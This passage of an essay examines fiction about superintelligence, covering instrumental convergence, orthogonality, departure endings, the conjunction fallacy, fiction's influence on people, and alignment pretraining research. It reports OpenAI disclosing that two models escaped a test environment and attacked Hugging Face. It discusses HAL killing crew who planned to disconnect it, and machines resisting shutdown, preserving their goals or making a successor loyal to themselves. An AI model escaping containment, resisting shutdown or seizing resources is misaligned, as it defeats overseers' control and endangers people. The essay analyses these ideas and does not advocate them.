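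The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described turning inward more carefully in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He distinguished an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers of the same quality. People outside an inward explosion could at first record what was happening and study it in slow motion, but they would soon fall too far behind. Perfectly compressed information looks like random noise to anyone who can't decode it, so in the end they would see something like a black hole from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, they would have to flee and would eventually be too slow to escape.

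The inward picture describes well how departure looks to the people left behind in this fiction. It also gets a little support from Hutter, who found human exploration already turning inward, since virtual worlds are easier to reach than planets and we can design them as we like. But he described present-day computing as growing both inward and outward, and this is the main difficulty for Smart. An inward explosion stops when the computers are as good as physics allows. If a kilogram of perfect computer is worth having, a second kilogram is probably worth having too, and the mind can get it only by going outward. Smart's argument works only if the signal delay between distant parts outweighs the benefit of the second kilogram. That may be true for some goals, but it would have to be true for every civilisation.

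Sandberg and his colleagues suggested a different reason for the silence. In their aestivation hypothesis, advanced civilisations have already expanded and are now dormant, waiting for the universe to cool. (Aestivation is the summer equivalent of hibernation.) Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can avoid most erasures by computing reversibly, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors. The background radiation of space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to a final temperature near 10^−30 degrees. Each unit of energy will then be enough for about 10^30 times as many erasures.

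By this reckoning, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy and used at the end of the wait, would power more computing than burning the whole observable universe today. Sandberg and colleagues also worked out a more realistic version, in which computing starts some 270 billion years from now, at about a hundred-millionth of a degree. At that temperature the formula gives a gain of a factor of a few hundred million, which would still make the wait well worthwhile for anyone able to sleep through it.

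Under the hypothesis, a quiet ending could be a very long pause in a story of expansion, because a sleeping civilisation would have secured its territory before it went to sleep. To someone living during the pause, the civilisation could seem content or absent. Sandberg and colleagues noted in a footnote that a civilisation with a truly bounded goal could stay at home and wait, because the energy in its own neighbourhood would eventually be enough. They added that staying at home is risky if the civilisation may have expansionist neighbours.

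Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) raised a serious objection to the physics in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. They pointed out that a computer doesn't have to dump its waste heat into the background radiation. It can use any system that has not reached equilibrium, such as two bodies at different temperatures, and the universe is full of such systems. Each bit of order in such a system can be used to erase one bit of error, at any temperature or date. Waiting helps only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up all the order in it. The same reasoning applies to a mind that prefers galactic-scale art to computing.

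Bennett and colleagues also showed that the cooling gives a civilisation an extra reason to seize even inert matter, because it could turn that matter into containers that trap background radiation while the rest of space grows colder. If they are right, an ambitious mind has reason to expand now rather than sleep. Their model treats the background very simply, and they warned that more realistic cosmology might overturn both sides' conclusions.

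Aestivation and transcension share a further weakness as answers to the Fermi question. Sandberg and colleagues admitted that a single unusual civilisation, or a group within one, could be enough to make intelligent life detectable. They replied that a large, old civilisation might prevent such exceptions within its own territory. That is possible, but it requires somebody to stay awake and enforce the waiting.

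### When the superintelligence began as a human

Eden complained that people use "singularity" both for a terrible threat from machines and for a hopeful future in which enhanced humans overcome disease, ageing and hunger. The optimisation argument doesn't support this division, because it is based on what an agent wants, regardless of where the agent came from. Enhancing humans is therefore safer than building machines only if human desires are safer than those of machines.

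People want many things at once, and they seem able to get enough of most of them, such as food, warmth and sleep. But one desire without a limit is enough to make them keep seeking more. Suppose a woman faces the earlier choice between keeping 10 units and trying for 1,000. 99% of her concern is for comforts, whose value levels off like the second agent's, and 1% is for knowledge, whose value grows in proportion to the units she holds. Keeping 10 units is worth about 0.990 to her and trying for 1,000 is worth 0.999, so she tries for 1,000. Ten units already satisfy her desire for comfort almost completely, so her desire for knowledge decides the choice even though it is only a hundredth of what she cares about.

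Now suppose that other people live among the remaining 990 units and that she would hate to harm them. She would gain only about 0.009 from those units, so even a weak reluctance to do harm will stop her. Human desires conflict with each other as well as level off, and in this example the conflict protects the neighbours better than her limited appetite does. The emigrants in *Brain Wave* are curious and considerate, and they leave younger civilisations to govern themselves. Greco is also curious but shows little consideration for others.

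Omohundro thought that a self-improving mind would clarify its goals and resolve such inner conflicts, which he saw as a common source of irrational behaviour. A person who did this would have to decide permanently how much weight to give her scruples, perhaps at a moment when she badly wanted something. Ordinary people never settle the matter, and their indecision sometimes keeps them from harming others. But Bostrom's point about bookmakers applies here too, since a superintelligent person with nobody to exploit her could leave the conflict unresolved.

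Humans also guard their goals much less carefully than a machine would under the argument. Bostrom described people who don't care much for children but decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake once it arrives. They may want to become people who love someone, or they may accept the change as part of a life they want, but in both cases they choose a new final goal in advance. A superintelligence that began as a human could do the same with far more powerful tools. An ending in which a superintelligence changes its goal and leaves is therefore more believable for an uploaded person than for a machine that checks every rewrite of itself against its original purpose.

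### Random desires and changing minds

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the claim that resources are useful for almost any goal. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asked which choices she would probably make.

He began by distinguishing what would be useful from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with his plans, but he doesn't try to make that much because he would rather spend the time on something else. If the superintelligence Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, conquering the world would delay her. Saying that a superintelligence could gather resources without giving up much already assumes something about her desires, because what counts as a loss depends on what she wants.

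Gallow proved that if Sia's desires are random and she faces two options with different consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either. He found some biases when she has three or more options or makes decisions in stages. She is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to prefer choices that give her further choices later. He found no general bias towards survival or resources. For example, suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends a game, or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same choice again. Her bias towards further choices makes her more likely to play Russian roulette. He concluded that these biases at best weakly support the view that disaster is the default result of making a superintelligence.

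Gallow's result is sound for random desires, but a truly random set of desires is very strange because it gives every possible history of the world its own unrelated score. Sia might rank a world with a million paperclips far above one with a million and one. The goals that people give machines, and those that evolution gave people, usually depend on how much of something there is. A mind that wants more happiness can use resources to make more happy minds, and one that wants more knowledge can use them to run more experiments. Gallow acknowledged that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task, but set the point aside for the sake of argument. He has shown that "almost any final goal" is too strong if it covers every conceivable goal. The prediction still holds for goals that depend on quantity, which include most of the goals in these stories.

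The argument for unbounded optimisation relies on the claim that resources promote an agent's goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin doubts that existing philosophical accounts of promotion can support the argument's alarming conclusion. On one account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more probable. The example of an agent that keeps recounting its paperclips depends on this account, since recounting makes no more paperclips. An agent that considered its goal fully served once it had probably succeeded would stop recounting. But for an agent that maximises expected value, any increase in the probability of success counts, whether or not philosophers call it promotion.

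The most recent challenge, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025), concerns goal preservation. It argues that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. If a machine counts sand until noon and then gives up that goal, it does what the goal requires before noon and no longer has the goal afterwards, so it never has a goal while neglecting the means to it.

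A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper thought the dispute was about words. The commenter argued that Gandhi wanted to avoid murder for its own sake, and that the minds worth fearing are those that want something harmful for its own sake. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him enjoy killing, because he cares now about the people he would kill later. A machine that maximises the total amount of sand ever counted would refuse a similar pill at 11:59. Southan and colleagues may be right that taking it wouldn't be irrational, but predicting what a machine will do requires knowing how it chooses, and a machine with that goal will keep it. Gallow also judged desire preservation the most plausible item on the list.

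The timing problem is more useful when applied to minds that don't calculate this way. A person who becomes superintelligent and gradually stops caring about her old projects hasn't made a mistake, though people often assume she has when they say she "lost sight" of what she wanted. The same is true of Samantha's change of heart.

### Whether greater reason brings better morals

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the standard case for the danger of superintelligence uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a machine will outstrip us at everything relies on a general intelligence like ours, only greater. The claim that it might still want nothing but paperclips relies on a narrower sense, skill at choosing means. People with general intelligence can ask whether their goals are worth having. To outstrip us at everything, a machine would need this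 ability too, and it might then give up the paperclips.

They are right that writers, including Bostrom, slide between the two meanings. But a machine may not need the wider kind of intelligence to be dangerous. In the handbook chapter *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) described intelligent behaviour as "complex behaviour that is conducive to reaching goals", and a machine with enough of that could outmanoeuvre us without questioning its purpose. Being able to question a goal also doesn't supply a reason to reject it. Charlie Gordon needed sympathy as well as understanding, and a paperclip maximiser that asked whether paperclips were worth making would judge by its own values and conclude that they were.

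Immanuel Kant would have said that reason alone can supply the missing standard. He held that we should act only on principles we could will everyone to follow, and that a perfectly rational being would do so without a struggle. "Take whatever you can reach" fails this test, since nobody who wants to keep anything could will everyone to live by it. If Kant was right, a mind with greater reason should be less inclined to strip the galaxy of resources, and the argument for unbounded optimisation describes a mind that reasons about how to reach its goals but not about whether it should pursue them.

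The usual reply starts from David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom preferred not to rely on Hume and instead borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. We may well call him irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning to get what he prefers.

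Kant seems to have accepted that cleverness can come without goodness. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he wrote that even a nation of devils could set up a working state, provided they had understanding, because each would see the advantage of laws that bound the others. His devils behave well only while they need each other. A superintelligence with no equals would have no such need, so any reason to expect it to behave well would have to come from his moral claim. That claim requires a capacity to be moved by principle, which a machine may not gain by getting better at planning.

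A mind that began as a human has a better chance of acting on principle against its interests, since people sometimes do, and enhancement might strengthen that capacity along with the others. We would have good evidence of this if such a mind left something alone because taking it would wrong somebody, even though it could have taken it safely and put it to good use. The closest example in these stories is the worlds in *Star Maker* that give up the energy of the stars, many of which began as ordinary people.

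## What a story can and cannot be evidence for

The worlds in *Star Maker* spare the stars because Stapledon decided they would. He could have written the same novel with worlds that learned of the stars' suffering and went on burning them, and no observation would have contradicted either version. Whether we can still learn anything about real minds from such an ending depends partly on how well an author can imagine a mind greater than their own.

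### Characters cleverer than their authors

John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, published "Bookworm, Run!", Vinge's story about an enhanced chimpanzee. When Vinge tried a similar story about a human, Campbell wrote in his rejection letter, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge took this as advice to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to write about them as children or in disguise. He later noticed a fourth option in a television comedy, where the superhuman was senile.

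Clarke, Stross and Keyes all use methods like these. Clarke keeps the Overmind offstage, Stross disguises Aineko as a cat, and Keyes takes Charlie Gordon's intelligence away before it gets far beyond the reader's.

Vinge came to think that the difficulty affected the whole genre. In *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of his NASA paper, Vinge (1993) wrote that writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed unknowable minds millions of years away, but their own reasoning now placed such minds a few decades away. In 2003 notes published with a later reprint, Vinge (2013) added that readers could sort space adventures by how they deal with superhuman machines, and that writers had "a bag of tricks" for declaring such machines impossible or keeping them away from the plot.

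Yudkowsky later turned Vinge's difficulty into a rule that characters can't be much smarter than their authors, because knowing what a far cleverer character would do requires being that clever. He allowed that authors can cheat by spending months on a puzzle the character solves in seconds, planting the means of solving it in an earlier chapter, or declaring that a clever-sounding plan works. These tricks help an author portray a faster thinker, but they help much less with a qualitatively different mind.

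The rule is about intelligence, and whether it also applies to goals depends on whether the orthogonality thesis is true. If it is, a writer can give a superintelligence a goal in one sentence, as Iceman does with CelestAI, and can't foresee only how it would pursue that goal. But if great understanding changes what a mind wants, the writer can't know the goal either, because nobody yet has the understanding that would change it. The least trustworthy stories about goals are therefore those in which a mind discovers a new purpose. Besson had to invent Lucy's discovery himself, and an ordinary professor explains it in the film.

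Vinge did suggest one way a superhuman might be easier to imagine. In an interview that More quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he pointed out that people are aware of only a small part of what goes on in their own minds. The self-aware part of a superhuman might be no bigger than ours. A novelist could then describe what such a being noticed and felt, although neither the being nor the reader would be aware of most of its thinking.

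Two of Vinge's novels show how far a writer can go without describing a superintelligence's life. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people come out of long periods inside fields that stop time and find that everyone else vanished in the twenty-third century. The survivors argue over whether something killed the others or whether they became something greater and left. A detective solves a murder among the survivors, but the novel never explains the disappearance.

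*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) changes the laws of physics instead. Its galaxy is divided into zones that limit how intelligent a mind can be, whether it runs on a brain or a computer, and the limit is lower nearer the centre. Superintelligences can exist only towards the outside, so the story can have human-scale adventures elsewhere. When one of them, the Blight, starts conquering other civilisations, the heroes stop it by making the slow zone surge outwards over it, which also cuts off many innocent worlds.

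The interviewer in Reason's *Superhuman Imagination* described both books as stories about people who have escaped the singularity. Vinge used the empty Earth and the zones so that he could write about such people. The second novel is therefore not evidence that great minds will keep to the edge of the galaxy.

### An invented case is not a sample

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, described catching himself making this mistake. During a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone said that Vinge seemed to think it wouldn't, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime*, doesn't seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a man who had never existed.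 Tunç's loss of hardware was fictional and couldn't be evidence, though Vinge's decision to write him that way was a real event and might be weak evidence.

A novelist who has written forty robot rebellions has only a record of their own decisions, whereas a doctor who has treated forty patients with the same disease has a sample, because the disease affected each patient whatever the doctor expected. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* (Nesov, Ravid and steven0461) defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the world from statements "invented and selected for the purpose of writing fiction". Selection is a problem even without invention, because a novelist who used only real events would still have picked them to make a good story.

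People can treat a film as a precedent even when they know it is fiction. Yudkowsky noted that people who had seen the *Terminator* films didn't hide in shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the plot. But when he asked people to suppose that someone built a very intelligent machine, they brought up that war as if it had happened on another planet much like ours. De Smedt and De Cruz think people can learn a great deal from stories, but *The epistemic value of speculative fiction* (2015) cites an experiment with a more troubling result. Readers claimed that they had already known a piece of information before they read it in a story, even though the experimenters had made it up.

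Stories also influence which possibilities people consider. Each bit of evidence halves the number of open possibilities. Yudkowsky treated the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, as a 100-bit proposition, one possibility among 2^100, or about 10^30. Ninety-eight bits of evidence would reduce these to four, and it would then be reasonable to ask whether the capsules were one of them. Someone who starts with the film asks about the capsules without that evidence. The numbers are only an illustration, but with so many possibilities, disproving the capsules would tell us almost nothing about what machines will do.

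Critics of the singularity sometimes make the opposite mistake of treating an absurd story as evidence against a claim. Eden found that they often attack film plots as if they were the scientific case for danger from AI, and even attribute those plots to researchers who reject them.

Yudkowsky and Soares have since written the story of Sable, which is as specific as any film. They don't offer the plot as proof, but it may still have the effect on readers that Yudkowsky described in 2007, because most people will find a boiling ocean easier to remember than an argument about training.

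### Why more detail makes a story more convincing

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports one of the best-known experiments on judgement. In it, 142 students read a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They had to say whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most of them (85%) chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. A conjunction is a claim that two or more things are all true, so it can never be more probable than any one of them alone.

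The students might have misread the question, taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with several other versions. Careful wording and training made the error less common, but 56% of people still made it when they had to choose which statement to bet on, as did 36% of a group of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

Another of their experiments applies to stories about goals. Students read about a Mr. P., an importer under police investigation who had once been convicted of smuggling, and ranked what the police might find by how likely it was. In one version, 23% of the students ranked his having killed an employee as more likely than his being a drug addict. In the other version, which said he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. Adding the motive excludes killings for any other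 reason, so it can only lower the probability. Similarly, a reader may find it more believable that Samantha leaves because she has outgrown Theodore than that she leaves at all.

Experts make the same error. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average of 0.47% for a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the result, points out that each group saw only one of the statements, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a break without an invasion.

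A plot can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely, because all of them have to happen. Suppose a story has ten steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones. A reader who checks them one by one may find nothing to object to, but the probability of the whole story is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. The same calculation applies to any novel and to *AI 2027*, a much more detailed scenario.

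But an unlikely story can have a likely ending. If five stories end the same way, each has an 11% chance of coming true, and no two can both come true, then together they give that ending a 55% chance. To reject an ending, a critic has to consider the other routes to it as well as the weak steps in one plot.

Tversky and Kahneman noted that scenarios make people overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed when each of its steps is likely. People underestimate the chance that such a plan will fail, because it can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely. This should make readers more doubtful of any plot that depends on a long plan, whether the plan is Sable's or the human heroes'.

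### What an ending has to do for the reader

Even an author who wanted to forecast the future would have to choose an ending that worked as a story. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, without warning and with nobody to replace it. He thought this might be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but less fun to watch.

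Stories need a contest, which is partly why so many lone superintelligent heroes fall. The same need affects stories about machines. In *The Matrix*, the machines defeat humanity only after a long war. If a superintelligence could win within hours, before anyone knew it was attacking, the author would have very little conflict to write about.

Readers also want the story to finish. A mind that might go on thinking and changing for a billion years has no natural ending, so the author usually has it die, go away or get what it wants. The ending generally needs a witness whose feelings the reader can share. Clarke keeps Jan Rodricks alive until the Earth dissolves beneath him so that he can describe what it looks like.

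Departure meets all these demands at once, so it would be popular with writers even if no real superintelligence ever left.

### Stories as thought experiments

Invented cases can still be useful. Philosophers often use them, as when they imagine a runaway trolley to debate killing one person to save five, and it doesn't matter to the debate that the trolley never existed. De Smedt and De Cruz argue that philosophers' examples and speculative fiction both draw on the mental abilities we use to plan for the future and to wonder what would have happened if we had acted differently. Fiction adds detail and feeling, which they think can help readers see what a philosophical position would involve.

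Bostrom's "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" and Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964) both suggest that if people can simulate minds, we may well be simulated ourselves. In the novel, a man who helps run a simulated world discovers that his own world is simulated. Only Galouye also asks whether a sadist who creates a world counts as its god, and whether the people in it have souls. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on the answers, but anyone planning to build such a simulation would need to consider these questions.

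De Smedt and De Cruz also think philosophy papers push people towards one of two opposing positions, because a paper has to reach a conclusion. In an experiment they cite, people who had just read fiction were less inclined to say they disliked uncertainty than people who had read nonfiction of similar length and difficulty. De Cruz interviewed philosophers who write science fiction or fantasy, and they agreed that the form has a value of its own. Their agreement is weaker support, since people who write fiction in their spare time are likely to think well of it.

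*Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details* raises a serious objection to using stories as evidence. It concludes that fiction should bias people more than a bare example does, because a novel includes the confusing details that a good experiment removes. A viewer's opinion of Samantha in *Her*, for instance, probably has a good deal to do with Scarlett Johansson's voice. De Smedt and De Cruz reply that bare examples mislead people too, since professional philosophers judge the trolley cases differently depending on which one they read first. This is a fair criticism of short examples, but it doesn't show that adding a story would improve them.

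The objection matters less when a story is used to test a claim that something must always happen. One coherent counterexample refutes such a claim, even if it is improbable or fictional. For example, *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* describes a machine that follows a rule to prevent harm to humans and makes Caroline's life pointless. The story isn't evidence of how often this would happen, but it shows that following the rule doesn't guarantee better lives.

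The counterexample works only if the result follows from the goal and not from something the author added for convenience. One way to check is to remove that addition. Without its invented physics, Williams's computer would need decades to remake the world and would meet more resistance, but it would still keep finding harms to prevent, so the result still follows from its goal.

Stories can also suggest possibilities that an argument has missed. Vidmar's *Thought Experiments, Hypotheses, and Cognitive Dimension of Literary Fiction* rejects as too pessimistic the view that literature can supply only hypotheses, not knowledge. But even a good hypothesis about the goals of superintelligences would be worth having. Someone reasoning only about matter and energy could easily overlook the need for connection that keeps Stross's minds at home. Vinge told *Reason* that science fiction might do for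 humanity what dreaming does for one person. Most dreams are nonsense, but sometimes people wake up and realise they have underestimated a threat or a possibility.

Writing a story may teach more than reading one. In *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology*, Uckelman (2024) defends writing speculative fiction as a way of doing philosophy, and Vinge's career is a good example. He had intended "Bookworm, Run!" as a straightforward extrapolation of technology, but when he tried to continue it, he found he couldn't say what an enhanced human would do.

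Other people's stories can also stop us from using our own imaginations, which Yudkowsky thought was the worst harm they do. A reader who knows *Her* and *The Terminator* may feel that they have considered both possibilities, machines that leave and machines that attack, when there are a very large number of others.

### Whether superintelligences would leave

Suppose a viewer thought, before seeing *Her*, that there was a 20% chance that real superintelligences would leave us in peace. The film should change that figure only if writers are more likely to invent departures in a world where superintelligences really would leave. If writers would invent them equally often either way, the figure should stay at 20%, as Roden's view implies, since he thinks nobody can know what posthumans are like before they exist. The same test applies to the six departures among the twenty endings from the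 close readings.

Suppose writers have a little insight, so that 33% of their stories would end in departure if the claim were true and 30% if it were false. One departure ending would then raise the viewer's estimate from 20% to just under 22%. Further examples would add less than the first, because writers copy each other, and every story with a different ending would lower the estimate.

The motives in the stories are more useful as evidence than the number of stories, because the motives can be checked against other arguments. If Vinge was right to doubt that a greatly enlarged mind would feel much for its former self, a superintelligence that was once a person might have no reason to stay for our sake. But this is only an argument that it would be indifferent to us, and an indifferent mind could just as well stay and use the planet for something else. We should expect it to leave only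 if it also has somewhere better to go.

Most departure stories invent such a place. If we remove it, as with Prime Intellect's physics, the operating systems in *Her* would still need computers and electricity, and their departure would no longer follow from what they want.

*Brain Wave* passes the same test. Anderson's emigrants go to other planets in ordinary space because they are curious and don't want to dominate the people who stay behind. They would have the same reasons to go if their ships were slower. So a superintelligence could leave for the sake of others, even with no hidden realm to attract it. But Anderson's characters are still recognisably human, so they are a poor guide to minds of a different kind.

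A superintelligence's departure might not be safe for us, though people who hope for it usually assume it would be. *Childhood's End* is a counterexample, because the children destroy the Earth as they leave. Anyone who offers departure as a reassurance has to explain why the superintelligence would need nothing from us when it left and fear nothing from us afterwards.

It might even be hard to tell that superintelligences had left. The survivors in *Marooned in Realtime* find an empty planet, which could mean that everyone left or that everyone died. Some of them are sure it was a massacre. They would need to find out what happened before counting their own world as a case of superintelligences leaving.

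## What the stories have done to researchers, readers and AI models

Yudkowsky has recalled that as a teenager he read Vinge's account of why he could not continue "Bookworm, Run!", in the collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, and realised what he would do with his life. In 2000 he helped found an institute that aimed to bring about superhuman AI as soon as possible. Within a few years he came to think that such a machine would probably be a disaster unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute changed its purpose. He drew these opposite conclusions from the same idea, so Vinge influenced his choice of subject more than his views on it.

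This is unusually good evidence of influence, because Yudkowsky named both the text and the decision that followed. But people usually make their lives sound tidier than they were when they explain them. A teenager already looking for a cause might have found the same one in I. J. Good's writing.

### Borrowed words and borrowed plans

Researchers have influenced fiction too. A few years after his paper on the intelligence explosion, Good advised Stanley Kubrick on computers for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). The ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills most of the crew after two of them plan to disconnect it, a plot close to Good's worry about keeping a machine docile. But HAL never designs a better machine, so the film has no intelligence explosion. The character who becomes superhuman is an astronaut, whom an alien device turns into a new kind of being.

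Dyson acknowledged his debt to Stapledon, but many other claims of influence are only anecdotes. *Visions of AI in Popular Culture* by Bieńko, Cegliński and colleagues (2023), a report by students at SWPS University in Warsaw, includes a commentary by Alek Tarkowski of the Open Future Foundation. He repeats the story that the iPhone descends from the communicators in *Star Trek*, but admits it may be an urban legend. Elon Musk has named SpaceX's landing platforms after ships in Banks's Culture novels. This shows he likes the books, but he might have built the same rockets without them.

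Heads of AI companies also use the genre's terms. On 25 July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI said on the podcast *Relentless* that "we are now, like, in the singularity". He said he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment "at the lunch table in a very not-serious way" (Zahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*). OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, while trying to complete the test. Musk also posted on X that we are in the singularity.

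Altman uses Vinge's word without much of its original meaning. For Vinge, the singularity is the point at which prediction fails, but Altman predicted in the same interview that it would be "hugely positive". In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he expected systems that can work out new insights to arrive in 2026, and perhaps robots that do real-world tasks in 2027 (Fortune, 2025).

Journalists covering the interview didn't agree on a definition either. Zahn explained the singularity as the point when technology can improve itself, which is closer to an intelligence explosion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, described it as the point when AI surpasses humans, and contrasted Altman's gradual version with Kurzweil's. Kurzweil's 2005 book, which helped popularise the term, predicted that humans and computers would essentially merge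 around 2045. Altman's announcement was about machines, and it could be true without any change in humans.

Other experts rejected his claim. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reported that academics thought AI could not yet learn while in use or make itself smarter. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

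Jackson makes a good case that this was not a singularity. The fact that the task was assigned is weak reassurance about safety, though, because Omohundro's chess robot also breaks into computers to serve a goal people gave it.

Stross objects when rich people take more than vocabulary from science fiction and treat it as a plan. In a 2023 talk, "We're Sorry We Created the Torment Nexus", he argued that science fiction writers are entertainers who put trouble into their books because it sells. The title refers to an internet joke about a company that proudly builds the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. The genre also inherited political assumptions from its early editors, including Campbell, and billionaires who grew up reading it can now spend fortunes on making it real.

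Some good projects have started with fiction. Robert Goddard, who launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, traced his interest in spaceflight to H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*. But while engineers can test whether a technical idea from a story works, they can't test whether people ought to merge into one mind, so Stross is most persuasive about goals. A reader who wants the future in *Accelerando* needs a reason beyond having enjoyed the book, especially since Stross, who wrote it, regards that future as a catastrophe for humanity.

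The objection applies equally to people who fear AI because of a film. In another commentary for the Polish report, Anna Mazgal of Wikimedia Europe asks whether European discussions about banning certain uses of AI are based on evidence or happening because enough members of the European Parliament have seen *RoboCop*. She offers no evidence that the film influenced them, and they could have had good reasons for a ban whether or not they had seen it.

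### What audiences learn from films

The Polish report includes a survey of where people get their ideas about AI. In May 2023 Ipsos interviewed a representative sample of 1,008 Poles in person. More than half said they learned about AI from the media, 35% from conversations with friends and 30% from science fiction films and series. Only 12% mentioned popular science books. Of those interviewed, 62% agreed that AI reminded them of robots.

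People who learned about AI from films were less hostile to it.

| Attitude to AI | Everyone (1,008 people) | People who learn about AI from science fiction films and series (300 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 33% | 24% |
| Neutral | 45.4% | 51% |
| Positive | 21.6% | 25% |

The first column includes the film group, which makes the difference between that group and everyone else look smaller. Among the other 708 people, about 37% must have been negative and 20% positive. With groups of this size, the difference in positive answers could be due to chance, but the difference in negative answers probably isn't.

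The survey by Bieńko and colleagues shows only a correlation between films and a better attitude to AI, although they concluded that films help people to develop one. Better-educated people were more likely to cite films as a source, and attitudes also varied with education and age, so films may not have affected attitudes at all. People who already like technology may also choose to watch more science fiction. The published results don't link anyone's attitude to a particular film, so they can't show whether *Her* and *The Terminator* have different effects.

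Duan, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024) reviewed earlier research in *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* and reached almost the opposite conclusion, that negative portrayals significantly increase fear of AI. The strongest relevant figure they cite comes from a 2017 study by Liang and Lee, who used a nationally representative American sample of nearly 1,500 people. Those who watched more science fiction were slightly more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, with a correlation of 0.06 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that less than half of one percent of the variation in fear is associated with differences in viewing.

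The review also cites a survey by Nader and colleagues. People who used entertainment as a source of information about AI were 1.39 times more likely to think it could take their jobs, and 1.39 times more likely to think it could conduct surveillance. A person can hold these beliefs about what AI can do without being afraid, and AI can in fact conduct surveillance. Duan and her colleagues wrote that the films "made" people more likely to hold these beliefs, but a correlation can't establish that the films were the cause.

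Several of the other works in the review did not measure an audience's reaction to fiction. Cave and Dihal surveyed hopes and fears in 300 works, and another study analysed 292 newspaper articles about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The review lists the number of included studies as eight in some places and nine in others, and its selection favoured frequently cited studies, though Duan and colleagues acknowledged that the results were mixed and that most of the studies were of medium quality.

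The Polish and American results don't necessarily conflict. Ipsos asked where people learned about AI and how they felt about it in general, while Liang and Lee asked about exposure to science fiction and a specific fear. A fan of science fiction could like AI and still be a little afraid of it. The Polish respondents worried most about AI becoming independent of humans, and 47% of them felt more fear than hope about it.

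To find out what a film does to its viewers, researchers would need to choose at random who watches it. The experiments that De Smedt and De Cruz cite used random assignment, but they were about invented facts and tolerance of uncertainty. Even a good experiment on *Her* would measure the effect of one more film on adults who have seen robots on screen since childhood, and a comparison group that had never seen any would be hard to find.

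### Training AI models on accounts of good and bad AI

Researchers can create that comparison group with AI models, because they decide what text a model trains on. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, mostly from the web. Developers then use post-training to turn it into a helpful assistant. The web is full of stories and articles about dangerous AI, so a model could learn from them that AIs deceive people and resist being switched off. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it.

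In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. These models are small by current standards. The researchers started with ordinary web text and changed what it contained about AI. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI. For others, they added millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the training text, in which an AI faced a difficult choice and acted well or badly.

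The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. The misaligned action usually served an instrumental goal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one question, based on *AI 2027*, a model designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

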